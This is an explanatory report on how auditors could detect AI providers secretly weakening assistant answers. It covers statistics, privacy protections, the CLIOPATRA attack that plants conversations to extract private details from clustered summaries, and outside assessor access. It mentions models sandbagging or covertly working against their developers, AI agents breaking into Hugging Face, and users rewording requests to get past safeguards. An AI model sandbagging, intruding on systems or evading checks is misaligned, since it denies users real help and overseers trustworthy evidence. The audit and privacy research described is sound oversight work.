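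Subtracting the unaffected group matters because what people ask changes all the time. The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index reported that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Just before the American tax deadline in April, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Suppose personal requests succeed 78% of the time and all others 61%, which are the rates Claude gave when rating its own success on everyday life and software. The weekend shift alone would raise the overall success rate by about 2.5 percentage points.

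A new model can also change what people ask for, which could affect METR's comparison of productivity before and after a release. If users save their hardest work for the new model, a simple comparison will make the improvement look smaller than it is.

This method would have suited the Claude Code changes of March and April 2026, because they did not affect customers who used the API for their own products. An auditor could have compared those customers' coding sessions with sessions in Claude Code. Anthropic can separate the two in its records, as it did for some results in the June edition of the Economic Index. The engineer behind the 6,852 session files had no unaffected group for comparison, which is partly why the cause of that decline is still disputed.

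### How much rates vary without a new model

An auditor needs to know how much quality normally varies before blaming a drop on a hidden change. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates of misbehaviour varied while one model was in use with how much they changed when the next model replaced it. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments, but the largest changes came with a switch of model.

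Chance probably accounts for some of the weekly variation. The researchers had about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations from a little over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. A problem that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 answers would turn up once or twice in a typical week, so its weekly rate could easily double or drop to zero.

Williams and colleagues also warn that OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during these periods. A provider could weaken help in the same way, so an auditor who treats all variation within a deployment as normal could dismiss the change they are looking for. The provider could prevent this by giving the auditor a dated list of every change to the serving stack. The study also tracked misbehaviour, not the quality of help, which may be more or less stable.

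### Selection in synthetic probes

Supporters of records can reply that synthetic probes have a selection problem too, because an auditor chooses the prompts. Williams and colleagues make this criticism of conventional safety tests, which often use prompts picked because they are likely to make a model fail. CrowdStrike's 50 coding tasks are not a random sample of anyone's work, so its 8.2-point gap does not show how much worse the model's code would be for an average Tibetan customer.

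The problem remains when public conversations are used as prompts. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for an image generator, while LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, had more conversations that tested the model's limits. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some of the outside researchers' questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat has more casual and creative use.

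However, a poor choice of prompts distorts a matched pair less than a difference in requests distorts a comparison of records. Both halves of the pair contain the same tasks, so picking mostly hard ones cannot create a false gap like the 24 points in the first example. It does change the size of a real gap. If a model's help is 10 points worse on hard tasks only, a set with 80% hard tasks will show a gap of 8 points and a set with 20% will show a gap of 2, and both results are correct for the prompts used.

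The auditor can correct for this by weighting each type of task by its share of real use. If 30% of real tasks are hard, the gap for customers is 3 points. An outsider needs the provider's figures for those shares, and the published figures mostly cover broad topics.

An auditor can make a similar correction with records if they know each conversation's chance of selection. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations where trouble is likely, then adjusting for the oversampling. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 about training language models. An auditor could read all 1,000 and a random 1% of the rest, about 11,000 conversations in total, and count each conversation from the rest as 100. If 300 of the 1,000 contain weakened answers and the auditor finds none in the rest of the sample, the estimated overall rate is 300 in a million, or 0.03%.

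Neither correction works for cases that had no chance of being selected. Weighting cannot reveal a trigger that appears in none of the auditor's prompts, or what happened to business customers whom a study excluded.

An outside auditor can measure the bias in probes more easily than the bias in records, because the auditor has the full list of prompts and can publish it for others to criticise or extend. Only the provider can address most of the biases in records, by including business accounts, following users who leave and introducing changes at random. Hidden differences in difficulty are the hardest to address, because even the provider may not know they exist unless it replays the requests or assigns a change at random.

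### Checking the corrections against a known effect

A provider could test how well these corrections work by making answers worse by a known amount. It would recruit consenting organisations, including API and business customers, and split them at random into two halves. In the first half, the provider would randomly assign each organisation either the normal assistant or a faster version that spends less time reasoning. In the second half, each organisation would choose between the two.

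The first half would give the true effect, because chance alone decided who got the faster version. Measuring it to within about 1 percentage point would take around 17,000 answers from each version if success rates were near 60% and 70%, and more if answers from the same organisation tended to be alike. In the second half, organisations with easy tasks would probably prefer the faster version, so a raw comparison would mislead, as it does in the invented examples.

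Analysts who did not know the true effect would then estimate it from the second half's records, using matching and before-and-after comparisons. They would repeat the analysis without the business customers to see how much leaving them out changes the estimate. A separate team would estimate the same effect by sending paired prompts to both versions and weighting the results to match the mix of tasks in real use. If the analysts' estimates came close to the true effect, auditors could trust comparisons of ordinary records more. If only the prompt-based estimate came close, the objection that records cannot separate weakened help from harder requests would be much stronger.

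## Privacy protections and outside access to conversation records

An auditor could learn more from conversation records by following users who leave, comparing narrow topics and tracking particular organisations. All three require more detail about what particular people asked, which privacy protections remove. These protections can also hinder the provider's own staff, as they did when Anthropic's engineers investigated complaints about Claude in August 2025.

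### What privacy costs the auditor

Anthropic estimated a rate of 0.03% for Fable 5's silent safeguard. At that rate, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would include about 30 with weakened answers. A system like Clio might group the sample by how the assistant fell short. Even if it put all 30 in one group, a minimum group size of 50 would cause it to delete the group, and the auditor would never learn that the group existed.

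Grouping by topic keeps those conversations but hides the weakening. Suppose all 30 belong to Maria's cluster of 400 conversations about training on many processors. The cluster is large enough to publish, but its name and description cover only the topic. The auditor could have a model mark incomplete answers. If it marks 20% of ordinary answers and 50% of weakened ones, the weakening raises the number of marked answers in the cluster from about 80 to 89. That number typically varies by about 8 by chance, so the increase would be hard to distinguish from chance.

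A sample of a million would help in both cases. It would contain about 300 weakened answers, well above the minimum of 50. These would add 90 incomplete answers to a cluster of 4,000, compared with about 25 typically due to chance. But Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts, so if only a few accounts had sent all 300 requests, it would still delete a group defined by weakened help.

The same limit applies to narrower questions. Anthropic withholds results for any overlap between groups that has too few users, so an auditor who searched for incomplete answers about processors from one country might get no results. In its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic also merged some clusters that were too small to publish alone, so weakened answers could be grouped under a description that covers several unrelated activities.

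When categories are fixed, readers can sometimes work out a figure that the minimum was meant to hide. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration, even though the system suppressed that category. Similarly, an auditor who sorted Maria's cluster into full, partial and withheld help might see that the figures for full and partial help add up to 370, and conclude that help was withheld in the other 30 conversations. Anthropic does not treat this kind of deduction as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

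Privacy review also makes it hard to follow up a lead. Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups could revise theirs only on public WildChat conversations, before a single full run on Claude data. Anthropic explains that repeated privacy reviews would have made the studies infeasible. An auditor who found a suspicious topic in the first run would need at least one more run to investigate it.

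Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing the results. They shared most findings about misuse but withheld descriptions of how users got around Claude's safeguards. The withheld descriptions could include some of the best evidence of a hidden safeguard, such as a cluster of conversations in which engineers had discovered that rewording a request produced better code.

### How well the protections hold

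These drawbacks would be easier to accept if the protections were reliable. *CLIOPATRA* tests whether an outsider could use Clio's published descriptions to learn private details about a particular person. The attacker plants conversations designed to be grouped with the target's and to make the cluster's description reveal the target's details. The planted conversations count towards the minimum cluster size, so a cluster can be large enough to publish even if only one conversation in it is genuine.

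The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They invented 100 medical conversations and added each in turn to 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of 47 possible diseases. Guessing from those details alone, a language model identified the disease in the target's medical history 22% of the time. With access to the descriptions from a version of Clio built on Claude models, the attack succeeded 39% of the time. On versions built with other companies' models, it succeeded 42% to 81% of the time.

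The increase from 22% to 39% is an average, so it understates the danger to some people. A more cautious version of the attack named a disease only when a description appeared to reveal it. Against the Claude version, it did so for 17 of the 100 targets and was right every time. Those 17 people would have had no protection.

Larger samples were safer. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious attack recovered the disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic's studies usually include more than 100,000 conversations. The method also worked outside medicine, recovering 56 of 100 secret access keys in a small test with invented coding requests.

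The main experiments left out Clio's final check, in which a model rates each description for privacy, but the researchers tested it separately. Across all four model families, 163 descriptions revealed a target's disease. The check would have removed none of them, and it gave the top privacy score to more than half. It screened mainly for names, places and similar identifiers, and treated age, gender and symptoms as harmless, although together they can identify someone.

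Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and told the researchers that it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026, it argued that planting conversations would be extremely difficult in practice. It publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling and human review. Anthropic gave the pilot's results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

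*CLIOPATRA* replies that this audit did not rule out the attack. Outside researchers and people they know may learn a study's details in advance, and malicious users already send AI services very large numbers of automated messages. Both points weaken Anthropic's argument about planting. But the attack also requires the target's own conversation to be in the sample, as it always was in the experiments, and planting more conversations does not make that more likely. If Anthropic drew 250,000 conversations at random from 100 million, each would have a 1 in 400 chance of being selected. The attack exposes a serious flaw in the design, but it probably poses only a small risk to any one person when Anthropic draws a large random sample.

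A simpler danger is that a description might copy private text. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, then grouped the conversations by topic. When the published summaries quoted example conversations, at least one planted string appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. The leaks stopped when Mehta published summaries only for groups of at least 25 conversations and removed text that looked like personal information.

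This result offers only limited reassurance, because the filter included patterns for the planted strings. It is also weak evidence about Clio, where a model writes the descriptions under instructions not to include private details. The loss of published groups is more relevant to an auditor. The defence cut their number from 54 to 32, although the 22 missing groups contained only about 7% of the planted strings and so probably a similarly small share of the conversations. A minimum size can therefore remove little of the data but many of the unusual topics an auditor might want to examine.

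Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users per cluster substantially, mainly to stop clusters from revealing which tools people use. This will make rare weakening harder to find. At Fable 5's estimated rate of weakening, an auditor would need to sample about 167,000 conversations to expect enough weakened answers to meet a minimum of 50 conversations, and almost 1.7 million to meet a minimum of 500.

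### What differential privacy guarantees

The other major companies' published systems also rely on filters and grouping. According to *CLIOPATRA*, OpenAI's system sorts conversations into fixed categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Google's system, ATLAS, removes personal information and then summarises conversations to categorise them. The researchers believe both are open to similar attacks but tested neither.

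Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It compares what a system would publish from two sets of records, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A system M is differentially private if, for any possible set of results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the chance of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, any published result is at most 1.11 times as likely with a given user's conversation as without it, so the result reveals almost nothing about that user. At ε = 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and at ε = 5 it is 148 times. Systems meet the guarantee by adding random noise, and a smaller ε requires more noise.

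Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, applied this guarantee to a system like Clio. The team, from Google Research, describes four steps:

1. The system converts each conversation into an embedding, as Clio does, and finds cluster centres with a version of k-means that adds noise.
2. It counts the conversations nearest each centre, adds noise to the count, and skips the cluster if the result is too small.
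3. A model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations in the cluster, choosing from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common ones.
4. A model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversations.

The model in the last step has no conversation to leak, even if it ignores its privacy instructions. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with their own simplified version of Clio on the public LMSYS conversations. They measured topic coverage, the share of topics in the Clio-style summaries that also appeared in Urania's summaries. The ε in the table is the total across all the steps, including the choice of the keyword list.

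| Setting | Total ε | Topic coverage | How often a model preferred Urania's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 90.7% | Not reported |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% | 62% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% | 69% |
| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% | 64% |

At the strictest setting, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and more than 90% of topics disappeared. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the noisy clustering, which put many cluster centres far from any actual conversations. Even this setting, which they call high privacy, has an ε of 5, so its formal guarantee is fairly weak.

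Surprisingly, a language model that compared the two systems' summaries of the same conversation usually preferred Urania's. Liu and colleagues suggest that writing from a few keywords can make a summary more focused. But the preference was about as strong at the strictest setting as at the loosest, so an auditor can't use it to detect missing topics. The model also rated both systems' summaries poorly, with average scores below 1.4 out of 5.

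Noise made the attack in *CLIOPATRA* less accurate. On the version built with Claude models, the share of the cautious attack's answers that were correct fell from 100% to 65% with ε at 50, and to 48% with ε at 25. These ε values are too large to offer much of a formal guarantee, so in this case the noise gave more protection in practice than the guarantee implied.

An auditor would also have to change Urania's keyword list. If the list contained only subjects, such as "Python" or "chemistry", the descriptions could not mention weakened help, however common it was. The list would need terms such as "incomplete answer", and enough conversations in the cluster would have to match those terms for them to be detectable despite the noise.

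### Why a strong guarantee can hide targeted weakening

Urania protects each conversation separately, but people usually have many. If Maria had 20 conversations in the data, the limit on what the results could reveal about her would be 20 times as large, with a total ε of 100 at the strictest setting. Protecting all of a user's or organisation's conversations together would fix this, but it would also hide any weakening aimed only at that user or organisation.

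Suppose a provider weakens its answers to one organisation, and the guarantee covers all that organisation's records. The published results must then look almost the same whether or not the weakened answers are in the data. If δ is negligible and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of detecting those answers is at most

5% × e^ε

At ε = 0.1 the limit is 5.5%, barely above the false-alarm rate, and at ε = 1 it is 13.6%. A larger sample or a better judge model would not raise it, because it applies to anything the auditor could do with the published results.

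Evidence of weakening is much easier to publish safely when the weakening affects many organisations. Suppose a provider replays 410 conversations, each from a different organisation, with a suspected safeguard on and off, has graders pass or fail the answers, and publishes only the gap in pass rates. Changing one conversation can move the gap by at most 2/410, or about 0.5 percentage points. The standard privacy noise for ε = 1 would then typically be about 0.7 points, compared with about 3 points of ordinary chance variation, so an auditor could still detect a gap of 8 points. But if all 410 conversations came from one organisation, protecting it would require noise larger than any possible gap.

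Urania loses so much partly because it publishes thousands of descriptions, each of which uses some of the data. An auditor who needs a single average loses very little. The privacy guarantee covers only what leaves the system, so an auditor with access to the records could investigate one organisation in detail and publish only a general finding.

### Who can examine the records

A provider that weakens its answers also holds the records that could reveal the weakening. An auditor who cannot rely on the provider's account has several other sources of evidence, each with a different weakness.

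| Source | What the auditor sees | What limits the auditor | Weakening it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes from ordinary accounts | Answers to the auditor's own prompts | Cost, and the provider's terms of service | Anything with a trigger that nobody thought to test |
| Users' own logs | Complete sessions from a few people | The provider decides what the files contain | Weakening present since the logs began |
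| Donated or public conversations | Complete conversations from many volunteers | Volunteers must agree to share them | Safeguards added after the collection ended, or aimed at businesses |
| Assessors inside the company | Models, code, documents and staff | The company agrees what they may examine | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Auditors depend least on the provider when they use probes. Users' logs can reveal a change, as they did for Claude Code in early 2026, but not always its cause. WildChat is open to anyone, but its conversations predate the safeguards an auditor would now want to examine. A new collection from engineers who train language models would be more useful, but many of them could not contribute because their conversations contain their employers' code.

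AI companies already let some people read users' conversations, so privacy alone does not explain why outside auditors cannot. According to Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats*, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all allow staff or other reviewers to read certain conversations, for reasons such as improving models or investigating abuse. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that OpenAI pays contractors for this work. These readers answer to the company, which decides what they look for. Letting a few outside auditors read conversations under similar confidentiality rules would add some risk for users, but the companies evidently accept that kind of risk for their own purposes.

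### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. METR therefore cannot read users' conversations under this arrangement. In its separate study of Claude Code, METR received only aggregate results.

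In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that study AI systems: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may receive saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to researchers. The quoted list does not mention customers' conversations. Some could be in the training data, because OpenAI trains on consumer chats unless users opt out, or in the evaluation data, because Deployment Simulation replays them.

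However, the announcement does not offer assessors a general search of customer traffic. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments concern models during training and internal use. METR will examine one large training run, and Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

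Apollo's task comes closest to a search for weakened help. Over four months, six of its staff will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether they have tried to while OpenAI's employees were using them. This would cover a model that secretly did poor work for those employees, but not a component that OpenAI had added to weaken customers' answers, because that component would be doing what its developers intended.

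Critics say these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

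Access to staff matters because the engineers who build a hidden safeguard know about it even if no test reveals it. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Readers would then at least know that evidence is missing, though not what that evidence is.

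Assessors also need time. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work often missed key details or was wrong. Assessors who gained access to millions of customer conversations would face the same problem on a larger scale.

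The companies worry that publication could expose trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that in early October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what assessors published. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports. Under the later agreement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require it to remove information in narrow categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the information.

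### Finding a hidden safeguard without reading conversations

Assessors may not need customer data to find weakening that a provider has added. Fable 5's silent safeguard needed a way to identify the relevant requests and a way to make the answers worse, and engineers had to build, test and switch on both. An assessor with access to the code, the live product's settings and the people who run it could discover such a safeguard even if it affected only one customer. Minimum group sizes and differential privacy would not prevent this, because the assessor would not be looking for a pattern in users' conversations.

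Measuring the harm would still require running some requests through the model. The provider could replay consenting customers' conversations with the safeguard on and off while assessors watched, and publish only the average difference between the two sets of responses. Assessors could also write their own prompts, since they would already know the trigger. Neither approach would help much if the model itself were sandbagging, because there would be no separate component to find or switch off.

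Assessors can examine only what the company shows them, so a company that wanted to deceive them could present a clean version of the product while customers used another. To check, the assessors could send the same prompts to the version they had inspected and, from ordinary accounts, to the live product. If the live answers were consistently worse, the company would have left something out of what it showed them. If the answers matched, the company could still be treating particular customers differently.

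Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has proposed measures that could begin before full verification is possible. Companies would pledge not to intervene secretly in their assistants' answers, whistleblowers could report breaches, and third parties would later verify that the companies were keeping the pledge.

If companies made a public pledge, a safeguard like Fable 5's would clearly break it, and engineers asked to build such a safeguard would know that. But the pledge would be difficult to word, because every company shapes its model's answers through training and most keep some details of their safeguards secret. A workable pledge might let a company conceal exactly what triggers a restriction, but require it to tell users whenever the restriction has made their answer worse. Evaders would then learn something from each notice, which Anthropic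 originally wanted to avoid.

Whistleblowing depends on somebody knowing about the weakening and feeling safe enough to report it. thezvi writes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety project, and warns that this may discourage others. A small team could also build a safeguard that few colleagues knew about. If the model had learned during training to weaken its help, perhaps nobody at the company would know.
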